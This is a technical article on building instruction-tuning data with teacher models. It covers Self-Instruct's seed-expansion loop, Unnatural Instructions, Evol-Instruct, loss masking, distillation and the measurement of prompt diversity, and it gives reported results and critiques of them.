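# Building instruction-tuning datasets from one teacher model: Self-Instruct, seed prompts and what the student inherits

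## Instruction tuning, teachers and students

Instruction tuning is the supervised training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. It turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into one that answers requests. People wrote most of the pairs at first, but since late 2022 developers have increasingly used other language models to write them. A developer starts with a few example prompts, called seed prompts, which people usually write, and has a model generate many thousands of new ones from them. A single model, the teacher, then answers all the prompts, and the model trained on the answers is the student. The best-known method for generating the prompts is Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *SELF-INSTRUCT*. This approach is cheap, but as the student learns to answer requests, it can also pick up the teacher's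 habits, including some that no reader could find in the data.

### Why a base model does not answer

A base model trains on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. This objective does not favour answering a question over continuing the page it appears on.

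Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the problem with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old, as Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. This is quite a reasonable prediction, because such a line on a web page could easily belong to a list of exercises.

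Wang and colleagues measured this failure by giving GPT-3 the written definitions of 119 language tasks and scoring its output from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers. GPT-3 scored 6.8. Its text was mostly irrelevant or repetitive, and the model did not stop generating. The test had no stopping rule, so a correct answer followed by rambling would probably have scored badly too. The score therefore does not measure what GPT-3 could do. T5-LM, a base model with a sixteenth of the parameters, scored 25.7. After instruction tuning, GPT-3 scored 39.9.

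OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own tuned models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argues that the tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

The line between base and tuned models has since blurred. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports mixing instruction data into the last part of base training, along with reasoning examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The developers remove the special markers that separate speakers in a chat. In a trial that kept the markers, the model printed them at test time and its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. The resulting model still counts as a base model, since it has only learned to continue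 text, but some of that text came from other models, so it is harder to tell later which teacher a given habit came from.

### One row of the data

An instruction dataset is a table. Each row holds an instruction, an optional input for the instruction to work on, and the response that the model should learn to give. GPT-3 wrote all three fields of this row from Wang and colleagues' dataset:

| Field | Content |
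|---|---|
| Instruction | Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels. |
| Input | Word = "hello" |
| Response | Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2 |

The boundary between instruction and input is loose. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same task could be split into the instruction "write an essay about the following topic" and the input "school safety." Of the 82,439 rows in the dataset, 35,878 have an empty input. Responses average about 19 words.

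Before training, a script joins the instruction and the input into one prompt and puts the response after it. Wang and colleagues varied the labels and line breaks between the parts so the model would not depend on one layout. Chat models generally use a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin.

### The supervised loss

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the response y₁, y₂, and so on. The loss for one row is

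L = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the response. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0, and most of it comes from the token that the model found unlikely. Training adjusts the weights to bring the sum down. The earlier tokens in the formula are always those of the written response, even where the model would have chosen differently, so the model practises each step from a correct beginning.

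This is the same objective as in base training, except that the sum covers only the response. The model takes the prompt as input but is not trained to predict it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) applies the same rule to conversations of several turns by multiplying each token's term by 1 if the assistant wrote it and by 0 otherwise.

The usual reason for leaving the prompt out of the loss is that the model's job is to write answers, not to guess questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic-English model, says that masking the prompt also keeps short responses from being penalised. The concern is presumably that the loss on a long prompt would otherwise outweigh the loss on a brief answer.

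These arguments are reasonable, but the practice rests more on convention than on proof. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared it with computing the loss on both the instruction and the output. With a training set of long instructions and brief outputs, including the instruction in the loss raised the tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers, from 4.42% to 9.78%. With LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the win rate barely changed (33.06% against 32.94%). They attribute the gains to less overfitting, which is a particular risk when the outputs are short or the examples few.

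*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compares 525 models trained with different weights on prompt and response tokens, across five base models and three datasets. The standard setting never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best of 35 settings was picked on the same benchmarks that measure the gain, while the standard setting was fixed in advance. The gain was above 10% in six of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and below 5% in the other nine. A small weight on the prompt may well help, but the standard loss is not badly wrong.

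The standard loss directly trains the student to predict only the tokens that the teacher wrote, and it does not distinguish a response's content from its style. In the row above, the student is trained to reproduce both the vowel count and the choice to write "Length = 5" instead of a full sentence.

### Distillation, with and without the teacher's probabilities

Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs. The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, whose *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained models on the full set of probabilities that another model assigned to the possible answers. They called these soft targets, while hard targets give only one answer. In one experiment, a speech-recognition model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy on the test set with hard targets and 57.0% with soft targets from a model that had seen all the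 data. The second figure is close to the 58.9% reached with hard targets on the whole dataset. However, the hard targets were the ordinary labels, not the teacher's top choices, so the experiment does not isolate what is lost by training a student on a teacher's answers without its probabilities.

For a language model, soft targets change the loss. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and let v run over the whole vocabulary:

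L = − Σⱼ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

For the first token of the "hello" response, a teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to "Length", 0.3 to "The" and the remaining 0.1 to other tokens. A student trained on the probabilities gets this whole distribution, while one trained on the written response gets only "Length".

Kim and Rush worked out the written-response version for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). The teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on those translations as if they were the correct ones. The loss is the supervised loss given earlier, with the teacher's text in place of a person's. Instruction tuning and this kind of distillation can therefore use identical training code and differ only in where the responses come from.

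The choice between the two versions usually depends on access to the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "white-box" for methods that need the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and "black-box" for those that need only its text, typically bought through a company's interface. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that white-box methods also require a shared vocabulary, because they compare teacher and student token by token. Training on text avoids this requirement. In the black-box variant that *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses, the student writes its own responses and trains on feedback derived from the teacher's text. Self-Instruct-style datasets use a simpler form, in which the student trains on a fixed set of answers written by the teacher.

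A written response carries less information than the teacher's full probabilities because it shows only one choice per position. But if the teacher samples its responses from these probabilities, the loss on the text equals, on average over many samples, the loss on the probabilities. A hundred thousand responses give a fairly detailed record of what the teacher tends to choose, including tendencies too slight to notice in any single response.

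### Who wrote the responses

Three arrangements look alike because in each one a machine writes the prompts and a model trains on the resulting examples, but they differ in who or what writes the responses.

| Arrangement | Author of the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | The same model that then trains on them | GPT-3 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment |
| Distillation | Another model, usually a stronger one | GPT-3 trained on answers by a later InstructGPT model |
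| Human answers to machine-written prompts | People | A next step that Wang and colleagues suggest: human experts improve the generated data |

Self-training can make a model's existing abilities more reliable, but the model has no outside source to learn from. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that small models that have to carry out tasks on real websites can train on their own successes only if they have some. A stronger teacher removes that limit, but its examples can also pass on its errors and mannerisms.

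Human answers to machine-written prompts seem to be the rarest of the three. *FineInstructions* (2026) is a partial example, because a machine produces the instruction-answer pairs but the material for the answers comes from existing documents. Its pipeline matches instruction templates to these documents and generates six pairs from each, of which about three remain on average after a cap on total length.

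Whether training counts as distillation depends much less on who wrote the prompts than on which model wrote the responses. Some 300,000 of the 2.15 million tuning prompts for Olmo 3 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. The tuning was still distillation, because the developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in their data with new ones from GPT-4.1.

The original Self-Instruct is hard to classify as distillation because GPT-3 wrote the instructions, inputs and responses and was then trained on them. Wang and colleagues write that the method can be viewed as a form of knowledge distillation, but one in which the source and target are the same model and the content transferred is whole tasks, each an instruction with its examples.

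Elsewhere, the Self-Instruct paper uses "distillation" more strictly. It says that Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project by Honovich and colleagues, was in that sense distilling because an already instruction-tuned model wrote its data, whereas Self-Instruct relied on plain GPT-3. The Self-Instruct researchers also kept their prompts, had a later InstructGPT model rewrite every response, and trained GPT-3 on the result, which they say "can be regarded as a distillation". In human evaluation, the new model did 10% better than the one trained on GPT-3's own responses.

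The strict usage is better for tracing inherited behaviour because it distinguishes when something can enter from another model and when it can't. The looser usage also has some merit. GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt when it wrote the responses, but the tuned model had none when the evaluators tested it. Training gave the unprompted model the behaviour of the prompted one, which is a kind of transfer even though only one model was involved. Self-training may also do harm. Wang and colleagues worry that their loop could amplify social biases that GPT-3 already had.

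A method with "self" in its name may still use a separate teacher model. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) allow a "self-improving" system to include one, as long as the loop runs without people. Alpaca, a descendant of Self-Instruct, used responses from an OpenAI model to train a Meta model, so it is distillation.

### Why not have people write it all?

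The main alternative in 2022 was to pay people to write the examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using a screening test to hire 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their written demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because users seldom sent instructions to a model that did not follow them. The work is slow because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it takes creativity to think of new tasks and knowledge to solve them.

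OpenAI kept its data private. The public collections were large but narrow, since researchers had mostly built them by rephrasing existing language-processing tasks as instructions. By contrast, 45.6% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of the public collections, FLAN and T0, and tested the resulting models on customers' prompts. Human judges preferred the FLAN model to a common baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, against 73.4% for InstructGPT. Some of that gap comes from InstructGPT's further training on human rankings, but the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than a version trained only on the contractors' demonstrations.

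Wang and colleagues set out to get that variety without contractors. They paid OpenAI about $600 to generate their whole dataset of more than 52,000 instructions with inputs and responses.

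## How Self-Instruct expands seed prompts

Wang and colleagues generated the 52,000 instructions from 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. Each seed task pairs one instruction with one instance, meaning an input and its response. The seeds vary a lot, and the copy on Hugging Face includes a request to plan a week in Seattle, a regular expression to write, a joke about PhDs and a request for advice after a break-up. Twenty-five seeds are classification tasks, where the response has to come from a small set of labels such as "satisfied" and "unsatisfied".

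### The algorithm

A loop collects instructions, and a second pass writes inputs and responses for them:

```
pool ← 175 hand-written tasks

repeat until the pool is large enough:
    draw 6 hand-written and 2 generated instructions from the pool
    show them to the model as a numbered list; the model continues the list
    for each new instruction:
        discard it if it is too long or too short,
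            or mentions images, pictures or graphs
        discard it if its ROUGE-L with any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more
        otherwise add it to the pool

for each generated instruction:
    ask the model whether it is a classification task
    if yes: the model writes a label, then an input that fits it,
            and does the same for the other labels      (output-first)
    if no:  the model writes an input, if the task needs one,
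            and then the response                       (input-first)
    discard duplicate instances, instances with the same input but
        different responses, and responses that merely repeat the input

train the model on the instances that remain
```

The prompt in the loop opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:" for GPT-3 to continue. This step relies on GPT-3's tendency to follow one request with more of the same kind. Generation stops at Task 16, so one call yields at most seven new instructions, and the full dataset must have taken some 7,500 calls even if the filters rejected nothing. Only the instructions have to go back into the pool, because this prompt shows no inputs or responses.

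ROUGE-L scores how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit of 0.7 keeps out near-copies. The ban on words like "picture" removes tasks that a text-only model could not do.

Self-Instruct sorts the instructions by showing GPT-3 12 seed instructions labeled "classification" and 19 without that label, then prompting it to answer yes or no for each new instruction. The distinction can be subtle. For example, one seed instruction asks whether a sentence is grammatical but also asks for a correction if it is not, so it isn't labeled as classification.

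For ordinary tasks, GPT-3 generates instances input-first, and its prompt always includes the same worked examples. One of these examples asks for the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel, but its response wrongly includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese".

Generating the input first worked poorly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence. Most of the examples would have had the same label, and a student could do well on them by always giving that label. In output-first generation, GPT-3 writes the label first and then an input to match it. For a task about whether a text is for or against abortion, it wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence defending a woman's right to choose. This ensures that the rarer labels appear, although Wang and colleagues still list producing balanced labels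 among the method's difficulties.

The sampling settings also differ between the steps. Wang and colleagues wanted varied tasks, so GPT-3 writes the instructions at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, and with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. It writes the instances at temperature 0, taking the top-scoring token each time, because a response mostly needs to be right.

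### One seed through a round

For example, a call might draw the seed "Give me the definition of the word" (example input "scarce") along with five other seeds and two instructions that GPT-3 wrote earlier. After "Task 9:" GPT-3 might then write the vowel-counting task from the previous section, "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." Both instructions are real, but the link between them is hypothetical.

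The new instruction doesn't mention pictures and is of ordinary length. Its longest common subsequence with the seed is one word, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.1, and it enters the pool if it also scores below 0.7 against every other instruction there. The classification check should be "no", since word lengths do not come from a short list of labels. GPT-3 therefore makes up an input first, the word "hello", and then writes that it has five letters and two vowels. The instance is not a duplicate and the response does not repeat the input, so it goes into the training data. The instruction can also appear in a later prompt as one of the two generated examples and lead to, say, a task about syllables.

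The seed tasks influence the entire run. Each call samples six of the 175 seeds, so any given seed has a 3.4% chance of appearing in it, whether the pool holds 200 tasks or 50,000. Over 7,500 calls, each seed appears about 250 times. A generated instruction in a pool of 50,000 has only a 0.004% chance per call. The fixed share for human tasks presumably stops the list from drifting into ever stranger variations, but it also ties the whole dataset to one research group's ideas. An open-source toolkit also uses six human tasks and two generated ones by default, according to CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.datagen.self_instruct.self_instruct*.

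### The yield and its quality

The run produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, and 82,439 instances. Classification tasks make up 22% of the instructions, compared with 14% of the seeds. Each instruction has only about 1.6 instances on average because every prompt gave GPT-3 the same worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the examples to get more instances per instruction.

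One of the researchers then checked 200 random instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the response was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three fields were valid in 54%. Wang and colleagues therefore warn users, in the notes that accompany the data, that 46% of the data points may have problems.

In one failure, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with Python code that returns a salary. Other cases are harder to judge, and the check seems lenient in places. A response on how to tie shoelaces passed, although its steps include wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end. With a sample of 200, the 54% could also be off by about seven points in either direction by chance.

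Wang and colleagues argue that the bad rows are still useful because most have the right format or are partly correct. This is plausible for a base model whose main failing is that it does not answer at all. A wrong answer to a question about capital cities still trains the student to answer a question and then stop. It also trains the student towards the wrong fact, which would matter more for a model that already follows instructions.

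### Two evaluations

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the data for two passes, at a cost of $338, and tested the result in two ways.

Wang and colleagues first tested Self-Instruct on 119 research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection, using 100 examples of each. The model had not trained on any of these tasks. Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score, measured as ROUGE-L multiplied by 100, from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early InstructGPT model, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues left later versions out of this test because OpenAI had probably trained them on the test tasks.

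Plain GPT-3 scored low partly because its outputs rambled, so comparisons between tuned models are more informative. GPT-3 scored 37.9 after training on 50,000 examples from the T0 collection. It scored 49.5 after training on the Super-NaturalInstructions training set, and 51.6 when Wang and colleagues added their own generated data to that set. The generated instructions were therefore about as useful as the human-made T0 data, and they added a little to the human-made Super-NaturalInstructions data, which closely matched the test.

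These research tasks lean heavily towards classification, so the second test was closer to what people ask of an assistant. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions about things like email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of them rated each response from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid), without knowing which model had produced it. The two raters agreed fairly well, and the published counts are from one of them:

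| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 |
| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 |
| GPT-3 + both Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 |
| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

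If a B rating counts as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model succeeded on 64% of the instructions and InstructGPT-001 on 69%. The claim that the method comes within 5% of InstructGPT is based on this comparison and holds only for the 001 version. InstructGPT-003, which was already available, reached 88%.

Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the generated data gave the best score on the research tasks, but it cut the number of A ratings on the new instructions from 112 to 83. Training on research tasks apparently pulls a model towards short, label-like answers, which suit that benchmark better than they suit requests such as writing an email. The test on new instructions is the better guide to whether a model has become an assistant, but it is biased because the people who wrote its instructions belong to the group that wrote the seeds. The average ROUGE-L overlap between a seed and the most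 similar test instruction is 0.34 for the new instructions and 0.21 for the research tasks.

### More instructions or better responses

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller portions of the data and had the responses to the 252 instructions rated in the same way. With the 175 seed tasks alone, 31.0% of the responses got an A. The share rose to 43.7% as they added generated instructions, but using the whole dataset raised it only to 44.4%, a gain of two responses out of 252. They estimated that the gains leveled off at about 16,000 instructions.

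The untuned model had no A ratings, so the 175 hand-written examples at the start of this curve account for more than two thirds of the total gain. They also did slightly better than 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, which reached 29%. The same people wrote the seeds and the test, which must explain some of this advantage. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's view that tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. It also suggests that a few good examples can get a model to start following instructions, and that the expansion widens the range of instructions it can follow.

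The output-rewriting experiment changed the original method by replacing GPT-3's own responses with ones from InstructGPT-003. After training on these, GPT-3 got an A rating 54.4% of the time, ten percentage points more than when it trained on its own responses and slightly more than InstructGPT-001.

Since the instructions, the inputs and the student were the same, the gain must come from the responses. Tripling the number of instructions from 16,000 to 52,000 had brought almost no improvement. The responses were also the weaker part in a check of 200 samples, where 92% of the instructions were valid but only 58% of the responses were correct. A set of prompts needs variety, but a dull or slightly odd prompt does little harm, whereas the student learns to reproduce any errors in the responses. It therefore makes sense to have a cheap model write the prompts and to use the best available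 model as a separate teacher for the responses.

InstructGPT-003's responses were probably longer, tidier or more polite as well as more accurate, and the ratings cannot separate these effects. The student also stayed well below its teacher, whose own responses got an A 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not try the reverse, with better prompts and the old responses, so the comparison between writing prompts and writing responses rests partly on the size curve.

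### Starting from fifteen examples

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), released the same month as Self-Instruct, began with only 15 examples, taken from Super-NaturalInstructions and divided into five sets of three. The researchers showed the model one set and had it write a fourth example. The model was InstructGPT-002, so a tuned model wrote both the prompts and the responses. Unlike in Self-Instruct, generated examples never went back into the prompt, and variety came from random sampling alone.

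Honovich and colleagues also made a stricter separation between writing a task and answering it. The model first wrote an instruction, an input and a line of constraints on the answer, such as a list of permitted labels. In a second call it wrote the response, this time always choosing the most likely token. When the model wrote everything in one call instead, a student trained on the data scored 45.2 on a validation set, against 46.9 with two calls.

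The result was 68,478 examples. The model then rephrased the instructions in looser language, which brought the total to 240,670. In a sample of 200 from the first set, only 56.5% were correct in every respect, so a tuned model's output still needed checking. Wang and colleagues found almost the same rate, 54%, in their data. This does not show that a tuned model's responses are no better, because the two groups judged different tasks by their own standards.

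Honovich and colleagues trained T5-LM, the smaller base model from the previous section, on 64,000 generated examples and compared it with the same model trained on 64,000 human-made examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on human data scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, 54.0 to 51.9. The model trained on generated data scored higher on LMentry, a test of elementary language skills, 42.0 to 34.6. Adding rephrased instructions to the generated data raised its LMentry score to 50.7 but lowered its Super-NaturalInstructions score to 49.3, probably because all 15 seeds used the Super-NaturalInstructions format, which the generating model copied, and the rephrasing made the format more varied. One of the five seed sets had constraints in only one of its three examples, and most examples generated from it had none. Students trained on data from this set scored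 41.9, while those trained on data from the other four sets scored between 46.0 and 46.9.

Their most useful experiment for the choice of teacher varied who did which job. They trained T5-LM on 2,000 examples from each combination:

| Author of the prompts | Author of the responses | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-002 | InstructGPT-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 (base) | InstructGPT-002 | 44.2 |
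| GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3 (base) | 4.1 |

Using a base model to write the prompts lowered performance by 4.5 points, and using it to write the responses as well lowered it by another 40. Honovich and colleagues conclude that an untuned model can write informative and varied prompts, but that writing the responses seems to require some instruction tuning.

The second half of this conclusion is too strong, because Wang and colleagues got usable responses from the same base model with a different set-up. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 a single task and the word "Output:", with no worked examples, and its output often began with the right answer and then continued with irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, stopped generation when the model started a new task, and capped the length. Much of the 40-point loss comes from the model failing to stop, which is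 simple to fix. The remaining loss is closer to the ten points in the output-rewriting experiment, although the students and tests differ. That is still a much larger effect than most changes to the prompts had in either project.

### The same seeds with later models

These results all date from 2022 and concern a base model from 2020. The field has since moved on from the original recipe, which Yang and colleagues treat as the start of a family of methods they call seed expansion. In one recent method from this family, the model invents its own prompts by playing different personas, without any human-written prompts. In another, an agent creates, tests and revises the data.

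In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) used the same 175 seeds to test whether small open models could replace GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They generated 15,000 instructions with each of three models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They kept the loop nearly unchanged, with six seed instructions and two generated ones in each prompt and a similarity limit of 0.7, but used a more detailed prompt template from Alpaca. Generating each set of 15,000 took about 20 days.

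For the inputs and responses, Roy and colleagues compared plain Self-Instruct with a version of their own. In theirs, the model first goes through a round of reinforcement learning, in which it writes instances and an automatic score rewards the better ones:

r = 0.0078 · Rew − 0.4421 · Und + 0.3212 · Nat + 0.1520 · Coh − 0.0274

Here Rew is the rating given by a small model trained on human preferences, and the other terms are automatic ratings of how understandable (Und), natural (Nat) and coherent (Coh) the text is. Roy and colleagues treat Und as a measure of complexity, which would explain its minus sign. A further penalty keeps the model being trained from moving too far from its starting point. None of the terms measures whether a response is true.

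In samples of 100 instructions per model, the new data looked much like GPT-3's:

| Model that wrote the data | Valid task | Suitable input | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Wang and colleagues) | 92% | 79% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 81% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94% | 83% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 76% | 64% |

The first column is a fair test of the original loop because the reinforcement learning affects only the inputs and responses. It shows that writing valid instructions no longer takes a very large model. Many of the instructions were even similar to GPT-3's, with an average ROUGE-L of about 0.62 to the closest match. The last column shows that wrong responses are still a weakness. Even after training aimed at better instances, about two in five responses were wrong for the smallest Llama model and more than a third for the other two.

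The students' scores are harder to interpret. On the 119 research tasks, the models trained on plain Self-Instruct data scored 6.04 (Llama 2 7B), 6.44 (Llama 2 13B) and 6.00 (Mistral). With the reinforcement learning, they scored 6.16, 6.61 and 6.13. Roy and colleagues stress that their version did better on 64% to 66% of the tasks, but the average gain is less than 0.2 points on a scale of 100. All six scores are also below the 6.8 of untuned GPT-3, and far below the 39.9 it scored after Self-Instruct training. A gap that wide suggests that the two groups ran or scored the test differently. Without scores for the untuned Llama and Mistral models, we can't tell how much the training helped.

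More data did not reliably help either. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model with plain Self-Instruct scored 6.53 with 5,000 instructions and 6.44 with 15,000, while the two smaller models gained about a quarter of a point.

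## Whether the new prompts are really new

In several of these experiments, thousands of extra instructions brought little further gain, possibly because many of the later prompts were not really new. A prompt is novel if it is unlike those already in the pool. A set of prompts has good coverage if it includes the kinds of things that users ask. A set can have plenty of novelty and almost no coverage, as ten thousand different questions about organic chemistry would, or good coverage and little novelty, as three near-identical versions of every common request would.

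Self-Instruct's filter checks only whether an instruction's wording is new. Wang and colleagues saw signs of a coverage problem in their results. Gains on the research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after hundreds of generated instructions, while gains on the assistant-style test levelled off after about 16,000. They suspect the generated tasks were too unlike the research tasks to help further.

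### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. If it has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

F = 2L / (m + n)

This is the harmonic mean of L/m and L/n, the shares of each text that the common words make up. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words:

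| New candidate | Shared words in order | F | At the 0.7 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the moon | 5 | 10/13 = 0.77 | Rejected |
| Write a joke about the sea | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | Rejected |
| Compose verses describing the ocean | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | Accepted |

The filter wrongly rejects the joke, which is a different task, and wrongly accepts the ocean verses, which repeat the original task. Longer instructions can share more words and still pass. Wang and colleagues' instructions average 16 words, and two of that length can share 11 words in the same order and still count as different.

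ROUGE-L measures lexical diversity, or variety of wording. Researchers usually estimate semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings as vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have nearly identical embeddings. They also warn that two ideas can have similar embeddings and still serve different purposes.

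### How the pool fills up

Even a filter on wording gets harder to pass as the pool grows. Suppose that each instruction in the pool blocks a new candidate with the same small probability p, independently of the others. With N instructions in the pool, the candidate gets through with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If p = 0.00001, a value chosen only for illustration, about 61% of candidates pass when the pool holds 50,000 instructions, and under 1% pass when it holds 500,000. Each accepted instruction makes the next one harder to add, so after t candidates the pool holds only about ln(1 + pt)/p instructions. At that rate, it takes about 65,000 candidates to reach 50,000 instructions and nearly 15 million to reach 500,000.

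The independence assumption is wrong, and it mostly makes the formula underestimate how many candidates pass. Prompts cluster by topic, so a candidate that resembles one poem request probably resembles many, while an unusual candidate resembles nothing in the pool. Suppose half of the candidates have p = 0.00002 and the other half have p = 0. The average is the same as before, but at 500,000 instructions about half of all candidates still pass. In a real pool, the acceptance rate should therefore fall more slowly than the formula predicts, and unusual prompts should make up a growing share of the additions. Paraphrases like the ocean verses also keep passing, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that the generator is still finding new tasks.

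### Asking one model a thousand times

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so if the prompt stays the same, each call samples from the same probabilities and the most likely ideas keep recurring. In a thousand calls, an idea with a 1% chance per call appears about ten times, while one with a 1 in 100,000 chance probably doesn't appear at all.

Some outputs can be far more probable than others. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro a thousand times to name a random colour and got 33 different answers. Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write exam questions in 200 separate batches of five. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The share was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition depends a lot on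 the subject.

Lingo and Chhajer argue that raising the temperature, the obvious fix for repetitive prompts, varies the words more than the ideas. They could not test this because GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting. Changing the examples in each request, as Self-Instruct does, should help more, though most of the examples always come from the same 175 seeds.

### Rewriting prompts to be harder

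Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), uses ChatGPT to rewrite each of Alpaca's 52,000 prompts in four rounds. In each round, a script picks one of six operations at random. Five make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding input such as code or a table. The sixth asks for a new, "even more rare" prompt in the same domain.

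"Write a poem about the sea" might become "Write a poem about the sea in which every line names a different port", and later a request for a shanty about icebreakers. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a sudden jump to very complex prompts could harm the student's ability to generalise. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges that it doesn't differ in substance from the old prompt, or if the response to it is under 80 words and contains "sorry". The second rule is meant to catch prompts that are too hard, but it presumably also catches many that ChatGPT refused on safety grounds.

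This produced 250,000 instructions, and ChatGPT's own difficulty ratings rose with each round. The *WizardLM* team trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In human evaluations, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test, which has more hard questions than usual, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. ChatGPT wrote the responses in both training sets, so the prompts probably explain much of the difference.

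Evol-Instruct adds much less coverage. None of its six operations is meant to leave the domain of the original prompt, and with four random draws, 48% of the prompts never get the one operation meant to create a new prompt. If the seeds include no tax questions, making the other prompts harder will not add any.

### Choosing the topic outside the model

Chen and colleagues use a script to make the random choice instead of the model. They prompt the model to write a numbered list of 100 colours and then give the one at a position the script has drawn at random. A thousand runs gave 383 different colours instead of 33. The number rose to 782 when the model also had to list 100 variants of the chosen colour and give one selected in the same way. If the model follows the instruction, the list contains 100 distinct options, and colours it would rarely name otherwise have the same chance of being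 picked as the common ones.

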